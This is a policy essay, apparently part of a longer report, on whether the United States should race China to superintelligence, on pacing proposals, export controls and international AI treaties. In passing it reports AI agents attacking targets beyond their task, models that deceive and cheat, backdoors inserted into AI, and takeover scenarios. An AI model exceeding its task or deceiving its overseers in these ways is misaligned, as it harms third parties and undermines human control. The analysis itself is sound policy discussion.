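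Fear of China is therefore enough to make someone want a race, whatever they think about losing control of AI. A pollster who asked only about policy might group Bessent and Aschenbrenner together, although they may have very different views of that danger.

### Why winning could be dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race by granting two assumptions behind it. They suppose that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that an advantage large enough to justify racing also makes war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home more likely.

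A national project makes war more likely because a rival would have good reason to stop it. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders might prefer to attack the data centres while they still could. A cyberattack or limited strike would risk retaliation, but doing nothing could mean permanent submission to the United States.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and find a problem with each:

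- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size would need enormous data centres, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

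Better security, Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project, would not remove the danger. China can keep up if its spies can steal the research, and it has a stronger reason to attack if they can't.

Aschenbrenner foresees this danger, and his offer to China is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack. But he would make the offer once an American victory was clear, when China would have most to fear from waiting. Chinese leaders would have to believe that a country able to overpower them would keep its promise not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot make such a promise credible.

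Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. They reason that such an advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up or intervene if it improved gradually. But methods of controlling one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and rapid improvement leaves little time to find new methods. So the fast progress that Aschenbrenner gives as a reason to race is also a reason to expect the winner to lose control.

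The danger at home arises even if the project's leaders keep control. A superintelligence that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any opposition in the United States. Amadori and colleagues add that a single engineer could insert a backdoor and take control. A race makes these dangers harder to prevent, because the project would have to work quickly and in secret.

Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators gives reason to doubt his trust in the American government. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police who obeyed perfectly, and would never have to fear a coup or a revolt. An American president could command the same machines, and there might be no officers left to refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions,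 but they doubt that anyone could work out how to ensure this during a race.

Someone who fears a seizure of power therefore has a reason to want a national project if they mainly fear chief executives, and a reason to oppose one if, like Alexander, they mainly fear governments.

This criticism applies only to people who expect a decisive military advantage. Johnson could want an "edge" in products and weapons without expecting the United States to overpower everyone. Katzke and Futerman also don't estimate how much a race would increase any of the three dangers. A supporter could accept that all of them would grow and still think them less likely, or less bad, than a Chinese victory.

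Their alternative is an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think countries could monitor it more easily than military AI in general, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and no country's economy would depend on it yet. This argument was more plausible in 2024. According to Revell, Bessent described Anthropic's model Mythos as a step towards AGI. If companies reach AGI by improving products they already sell, inspectors will find it hard to enforce a ban on AGI without interfering with those products.

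### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Many supporters of a race expect alignment research to make superintelligence safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would address only one of five catastrophic risks. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, which is broader than human extinction.

| Risk | How it could happen | Would alignment remove it? |
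|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | AI seeks power in order to pursue goals that people did not intend | Yes |
| Misuse of aligned AGI | A person or group uses it to dominate the world | No, it would also take limits on who has access |
| Preventive war | A country attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI | No, it would also take a political agreement |
| Accumulating disruption | One shock after another weakens society until it collapses | No, it would also take more resilient institutions |
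| Gradual handover | Competition pushes people to give more and more power to AI, even though each system does as it is told | No, it would also take a way to restrain the competition |

Suppose each of five risks, including misaligned AI, has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then about 23%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. Someone else might also put the risk at 23% but think that all of it comes from misaligned AI, so that solving alignment would reduce it to zero. A lead that gave researchers enough time to solve alignment would be far more valuable to that person.

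The risks may not be fully independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI could suggest that misuse is more likely, presumably because a would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys. They also accept that aligned AI could help with the other four dangers. But they think laws, treaties and public debate would still matter, and these take time that a race would not allow.

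Some supporters of racing reply that faster AI progress also speeds up safety research, because researchers can study more capable systems and use them as assistants. Johnson similarly said after the White House meeting that safety innovation continues as long as innovation does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that better models can help, but argue that racing leaves less time to use them. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Companies and governments would also have a reason to move staff and computing power away from safety. And finding that a model is dangerous is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

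Aschenbrenner also thinks a close race would be extremely dangerous, but he thinks the United States could get far enough ahead to avoid one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, partly because of theft. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop the most determined efforts of a powerful state.

They also question whether being first would be enough. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's systems, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind. If so, the leader would need a large lead, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Rapid AI self-improvement might create such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that everyone would lose control of the AI.

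### Would a rival race anyway?

Supporters of a race can accept most of these objections and still argue that China will race whatever the United States does. If so, most of the danger would exist anyway, and holding back would only let China win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing can provoke a rival, a point they later repeated with Rendall. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public rhetoric or known investments that it was racing to AGI.

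Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require China to be racing already. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and admitted that he did not know their intentions. He expected them to notice as AI became more capable and companies spent far more on it. Evidence from 2025 can't disprove that forecast. If China did start a project, American talk of winning might have provoked it, so the project wouldn't prove the forecast either.

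Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much depends on what China would do. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider China building it as bad as extinction, because China would either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. On these figures they should build it, since that is the lower risk.

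The example leaves out the risks of war and a seizure of power. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of ruining the project. The United States would then have only about a 73% chance of avoiding all three dangers, so building superintelligence would carry a 27% risk. If China also won one race in five, the risk would rise to about 42%. Racing would then make sense only if China was more than 42% likely to build superintelligence while the United States held back. Someone sure that China will race anyway can accept all these added dangers and still want to race.

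The result also depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agreed with him could think China was certain to build superintelligence and still refuse to race, if they expected a race to make extinction more likely.

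Even if China is certain to race, the United States gains little by going faster while Chinese spies can steal its work, because each American breakthrough would help both countries and leave less time for safety. Aschenbrenner writes that private AI companies "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. By his own reasoning, the United States should secure its laboratories before speeding up.

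## Can a country seek a lead and an agreement at the same time?

Dario Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, slow its own development and negotiate with China about safety. These aims can support each other. A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and it may be able to trade part of its lead for a rival's restraint. But the aims can also conflict, because the measures that keep a rival behind may make the rival unwilling to negotiate.

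### How much time a lead can buy

A developer that is six months ahead can stop for six months before its rival catches up, or work at half speed for a year. Either way, it reaches a given level of capability six months later than it would have at full speed. If the rival doesn't slow down, a lead can't provide more time than that, because with any longer delay the rival will be the first to build whatever is dangerous.

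The value of a lead therefore depends on how much time safety research needs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Using an entire 12-month lead for that work would provide only the low end of that range.

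Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

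Lifland also wants to keep a lead as a fallback. He and Amodei disagree about how much safety a lead can provide without an agreement. Two people with the same P(doom) can disagree about this if one thinks six months of research would be enough and the other thinks ten years are necessary, because a lead could cover only the shorter period.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

A country could also compete without trying to dominate if it expected rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed such a strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

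Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead would act before it was overpowered. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs, and bomb the data centres if those failed. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, it rests on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds.

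Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the stand-off more stable by building data centres away from cities and having governments explain in advance how they would escalate. The United States would still compete with China, for example by making more chips at home and using AI in its armed forces. It would also track chips and guard its models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The strategy does not depend on Beijing worrying about losing control of AI, because a government that feared only defeat would have the same reason to sabotage its rival.

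Katzke and Futerman argued that this threat of attack is one reason a national project would make war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to foresee the attack and hold back. For that to work, each side must see that the other is getting close to dominance early enough to act. This is hard if the decisive progress comes from AI improving itself inside existing data centres. A government could miss the danger, or mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Barnett and Scher, who rated the strategies earlier, thought that relying on sabotage carried a high risk of war.

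### How Amodei came to support pacing

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a lead before an agreement. The coalition would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei expected the adversaries to accept terms once they could no longer compete.

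In January 2026 he still wanted the lead, but put more weight on the danger of rushing. Semafor summarised his essay of that month as saying that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He argued that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls because Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap by training on its models' output without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

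The debate about slowing down became much more public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei published his call for pacing four days later and gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

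Both developments are reasons to think AI more dangerous, but Amodei's argument also depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he now expects a delay to produce useful research. Someone could come to support a slowdown for this reason without raising their P(doom).

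Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed P(doom). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he criticises people who imagine that building AI is "like rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. Because he treats the risk as conditional on these choices, he can give a high overall estimate and still want to build the technology.

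### What the two essays ask for

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November 2026. It is mainly about American law, while the September essay also covered coordination between countries.

| Who would act | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Admit outside evaluators with the access of employees; agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Assess the risks of each new frontier model before training or internal use; wait before using it to improve later models |
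| US government | Help companies to coordinate legally; seek coordination with China while keeping export controls | Require testing; gain the power to block releases and training runs; pass three bills on chips |
| China | Coordinate on safety as far as possible, with checks on compliance | Little beyond the September plan |

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. Amodei wants it to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without people intervening in or understanding the process. The government could also block models that became more capable without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

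Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

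Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not make AI safe. Someone who puts the risk at 15% and supports a treaty to halt development could agree with him about the benefits and authoritarian states, and disagree only about whether developers can make AI safe in the time available.

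On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

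Altman and Brockman's proposal restrains AI more directly than a waiting period does, since a company without good enough safeguards might have to stop at a limit for years. But Parekh notes that they give the government no role and propose no other means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. If only American companies observed the limits, they would control the most advanced AI only until a Chinese company overtook them.

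### How much the proposals would slow AI

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time some of these measures would gain. Lifland reports the first three estimates in the table. The last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
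|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's main training | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

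The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the 60–90 day wait very uncertain.

Even so, the table shows that a lead may be too short to rely on. Amodei's proposed waiting period would use two to five months of a six-to-twelve-month lead if China matched the old American pace. The cap would use all of it. Larsen and Dean think that even the extra year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as an internationally agreed slowdown or MIRI's treaty.

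A cap is also easier to check than a safety threshold. Companies would report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and moves most of that to serving customers and safety work. An auditor can measure these shares, whereas people can dispute at length whether a model's safeguards match its abilities.

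### Where people who accept the danger disagree

Some critics of pacing think Amodei's reasons for wanting a lead contradict his reasons for slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

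Amodei can answer this objection if superintelligence can be controlled but learning how takes time. A lead is then valuable because it provides that time, and rushing would waste it. The objection is much stronger for someone who thinks researchers won't learn to control superintelligence for decades, because no realistic lead lasts that long.

Amodei says that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by setting an example, and that this works better if it is the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is too optimistic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example is still woefully inadequate, so it isn't worth encouraging everyone to go faster. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he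 supports Amodei's three bills on chips.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a firmer stop, with progress in the most advanced AI methods paused until security and alignment are ready. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Because his estimate assumes that pace, it isn't directly comparable with Amodei's 10–25%.

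In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), the pattern is reversed, and people with different forecasts agree about China. Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Neither number is a P(doom), since such an AI might be safe.

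| | Ege Erdil | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% | More than 50% |
| Expected timing | Full automation in 2040 (median) | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| View of China | Stop antagonising it if a treaty will be necessary | The same |

The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Both think even a 20% chance is high enough that society needs a plan. They disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and how much it matters that today's AIs are mostly nice. How AIs will treat people affects how much a lead is worth. Someone who expects advanced AI to stay friendly can worry mainly about who builds it, while someone who doesn't will want much more time, which requires China's cooperation.

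### Would the lead survive a slowdown?

The United States seems to give up less by slowing down when its lead is measured in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI computing power. If China put half of its computing power into research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own. The United States would then have 17 times as much computing power left as China for everything else, including defence.

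Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. These figures allow an estimate of what a 15% cap might do to a six-month lead, assuming that the Chinese company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example.

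The capped American company would have about 82% as much computing power for this research as its Chinese rival (3.5 × 15% ÷ 64%) and work at about 90% of the rival's speed. It would lose about one month of its lead every ten months, so the lead would last around five years. That is far better than the previous table suggests, because a Chinese company with fewer chips cannot work as fast as the American company did before the cap.

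The result depends on how each country organises its research. Suppose China pooled all its computing power in one project while five American companies split theirs equally. Each company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. Under the same cap, an American company would work at about 64% of China's speed, and a six-month lead would last about 17 months. This gives even people who want to slow down a reason to support a national project, or at least to let companies share research.

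The steady gap between American and Chinese models also suggests that the lead depends on more than computing power. If American companies had been doing research almost twice as fast for a long time, the gap should have widened. One likely reason it hasn't is that Chinese companies copy American models. Parrack warns that the lead is largely an illusion if China can take it overnight, and wants the United States to slow down and use the time to secure its laboratories.

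When a rival can copy the leader's work, the lead is harder to extend, but the leader also loses less by slowing down. A rival that makes progress only by copying will slow down when the leader does, and will stay just as far behind. Slowing down is most dangerous if the rival copies everything the leader has and can then improve on it alone.

A company that slows down to work more carefully could end up just as far along, because it might avoid failures that cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. More care would have prevented these delays only if haste caused the failures, which the incidents alone don't prove.

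### Would denying chips prevent an agreement?

Export controls can prolong a lead, but they may also convince China that the United States will never treat it as an equal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to give China a reason to accept a deal that paces both countries.

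An example with illustrative figures shows when such a threat might work. Suppose a race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and a deal carries 5%, but the deal leaves China permanently in second place. If a race ends safely, China has a 30% chance of coming first with its current supply of chips, or 10% if the United States restricts that supply. China values first place at 1 and catastrophe at 0.

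| Value of second place to Beijing | Race with present chips | Race while throttled | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The risk of catastrophe is the same in every row, but Beijing's choice depends on how much it values coming second. At 0.6, Beijing prefers the deal without being threatened. At 0.4, it prefers the deal only if the alternative is racing with fewer chips, so the threat works. At 0.2, it races either way. The threat would therefore backfire if it made Chinese leaders think of second place as permanent submission and lowered the value they place on it from 0.4 to 0.2.

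A threat also works only if the United States will withdraw it in return for an agreement. Goldstein and Salib would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination, which protects the American lead but leaves the United States with less to offer. China might still agree if its government feared losing control of AI, since an agreement would make it safer even without more chips.

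Some in China distrust the idea of an American lead. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which a columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply suggests that a Chinese official could see arms control as a step towards defeat, however good its terms.

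Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, doesn't want the leading companies, especially Anthropic, to control the most advanced AI. In a blog post translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he writes that everyone should have cheap and open access to it. He expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build it anyway. Liu doesn't speak for his government, but his post shows how someone can dislike a race, feel trapped in it, and still not want the other side to win.

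The two governments have so far been able to talk while the United States restricts chip exports. AI was on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and in September they agreed to the talks and incident-reporting channel described earlier. Amodei welcomed both. But reporting an accident doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so these steps don't show that China would accept limits on its AI development while under export controls.

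The controls have since become stricter. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that the United States could bargain with China over such controls or enforce them strictly, but they think it will more likely end up somewhere in between.

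Weak enforcement of export controls could undermine both a lead and an agreement, since China would resent the controls and get many of the chips anyway. More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). That is enough power for roughly a million H100s. Smuggled chips would also be the easiest for China to leave out of a declaration to inspectors.

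## Why do some who doubt catastrophe still want binding international rules?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, said in 2023 that there was no evidence of an existential threat from AI. By then he had spent more than a decade campaigning for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that many of AI's dangers come from "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". The two positions are consistent because a weapon that people trust too much can kill the wrong person even if it isn't intelligent.

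Other supporters of binding rules want to protect people from discrimination and surveillance, or to give poorer countries a share of the technology. These arguments don't depend on a risk of extinction, although some people who make them fear extinction too.

### Rights and present harms

AI can already do a lot of harm when employers, police forces and governments rely on it. A hiring system may reject qualified women because it learned from a company's past decisions, and a government can use face recognition to identify people at a protest. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that researchers can demonstrate present harms but not the danger of extinction. It says that after 60 years nobody has seen what the extinction scenarios require, such as AI that improves itself. It calls for immediate governance of job losses, bias and concentrated computing power.

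The claim about self-improvement quickly became dated. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's help in building its successors as a reason to slow down. But someone could drop that claim and keep the rest of the argument, because people can lose jobs to biased algorithms whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

One reason to make the rules international, beyond the harm itself, is that companies sell the same systems in many countries. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that the current patchwork of standards can create cross-border harms and make them worse. In human rights treaties, by contrast, governments promise each other to respect the rights of their own residents, even when what happens inside a country doesn't affect its neighbours.

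The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, has written such a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must guard against discrimination and protect privacy when public authorities use AI. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates.

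The treaty applies directly to private companies acting for public authorities, but each signatory decides how to deal with other companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will hold private companies to the same obligations, the European Union will use its own AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The treaty also leaves out national defence, and signatories don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Someone who mainly fears surveillance by intelligence agencies would therefore gain little from it.

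The treaty does not bind anyone yet because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, which signed under President Biden. Only the European Union had ratified it, after the European Parliament approved the step by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

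A government could sign whatever it thought the odds of catastrophe were, so its signature is weak evidence of its view. The United Kingdom signed less than a year after hosting a summit that emphasised existential risk, but most other signatories have published no estimate of those odds.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can make these judgements. They also worry that nobody would be held responsible for an unlawful killing if no person had chosen the target.

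A separate objection is that killing by machine violates human dignity even when the machine picks a lawful target. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Better AI could weaken the legal objection, for example by making fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but it would not answer the objection about dignity.

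In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis asked countries to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI in its many forms, not just in weapons. His concerns included discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, inequality and lost jobs. He gave no odds of catastrophe, and he may not have thought the risk was low, since the same message warned that some technical advances might endanger human survival. But most of his reasons for a treaty would apply even if extinction were impossible.

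Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Before a conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

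On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. This adds no new limits, so until countries agree on more, autonomous weapons are subject only to the laws of war that already apply to all weapons. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, says in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

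Critics of this outcome included Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence. Human rights groups were also disappointed, but their objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on superintelligence, so someone's support for a weapons treaty is poor evidence of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

A weapons treaty can do some good without the major powers. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban landmines stopped seeking consensus and negotiated their own treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world's countries gave up a weapon that mainly kills and injures civilians. A treaty to prevent superintelligence, by contrast, would fail if even one country built superintelligence, so its supporters need both the United States and China to join.

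Partial treaties can also lose members that feel threatened by a country outside the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Countries may find autonomous weapons even harder to give up while a hostile neighbour is building them.

### A share of the technology and a say in the rules

Building advanced AI takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and scarce expertise, and the United States and China have most of the computing power. Poorer countries will have to live with AI systems designed elsewhere, often with little data in their languages. Many of their governments want better access to the technology and a say in the rules.

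The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, South Africa, Russia and China, made this demand at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Their leaders declared that global AI governance should "address the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South". They also wanted global governance to respect national regulation, so they were not clearly asking for binding rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Brazil's President Lula called for regulation of AI and large technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Neither Lula nor the BRICS leaders gave odds of catastrophe, and people can argue for a fairer share without believing the odds are low.

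Some academics go further and object to how rich countries talk about extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a charge by one of its authors that such talk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before today's language models existed. But it accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, and questions only the view that it matters most.

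UN members adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It led to a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy, and to a Global Dialogue, in which governments compare their approaches. Neither covers military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (AFP, 2026), but the panel cannot give orders to governments or companies. In the compact, UN members also called for ways to fund AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries through voluntary contributions. The compact therefore gives these countries a say without obliging anyone to share chips, data or money.

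Some richer countries resist giving the UN even this role. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU had ratified the Council of Europe's treaty six months earlier, so it does not oppose all international rules on AI.

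Wanting a fairer share can also be a reason to oppose a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would give the United States and China a veto and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Someone who wants binding rules to give poorer countries more power could reasonably reject it.

### AI as a normal technology

Not everyone who doubts catastrophe wants a treaty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about discrimination, surveillance and inequality, but oppose most restrictions on who may build AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to change the economy because organisations had to adapt. They also expect companies to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so an AI that misread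 its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would probably fail those tests first.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Gunitsky, think that numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, so they don't offer a low estimate. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. No such measurement could tell us whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor are low-risk believers only in a loose sense, because they think the danger is too speculative to justify restrictive policies but don't say how likely it is.

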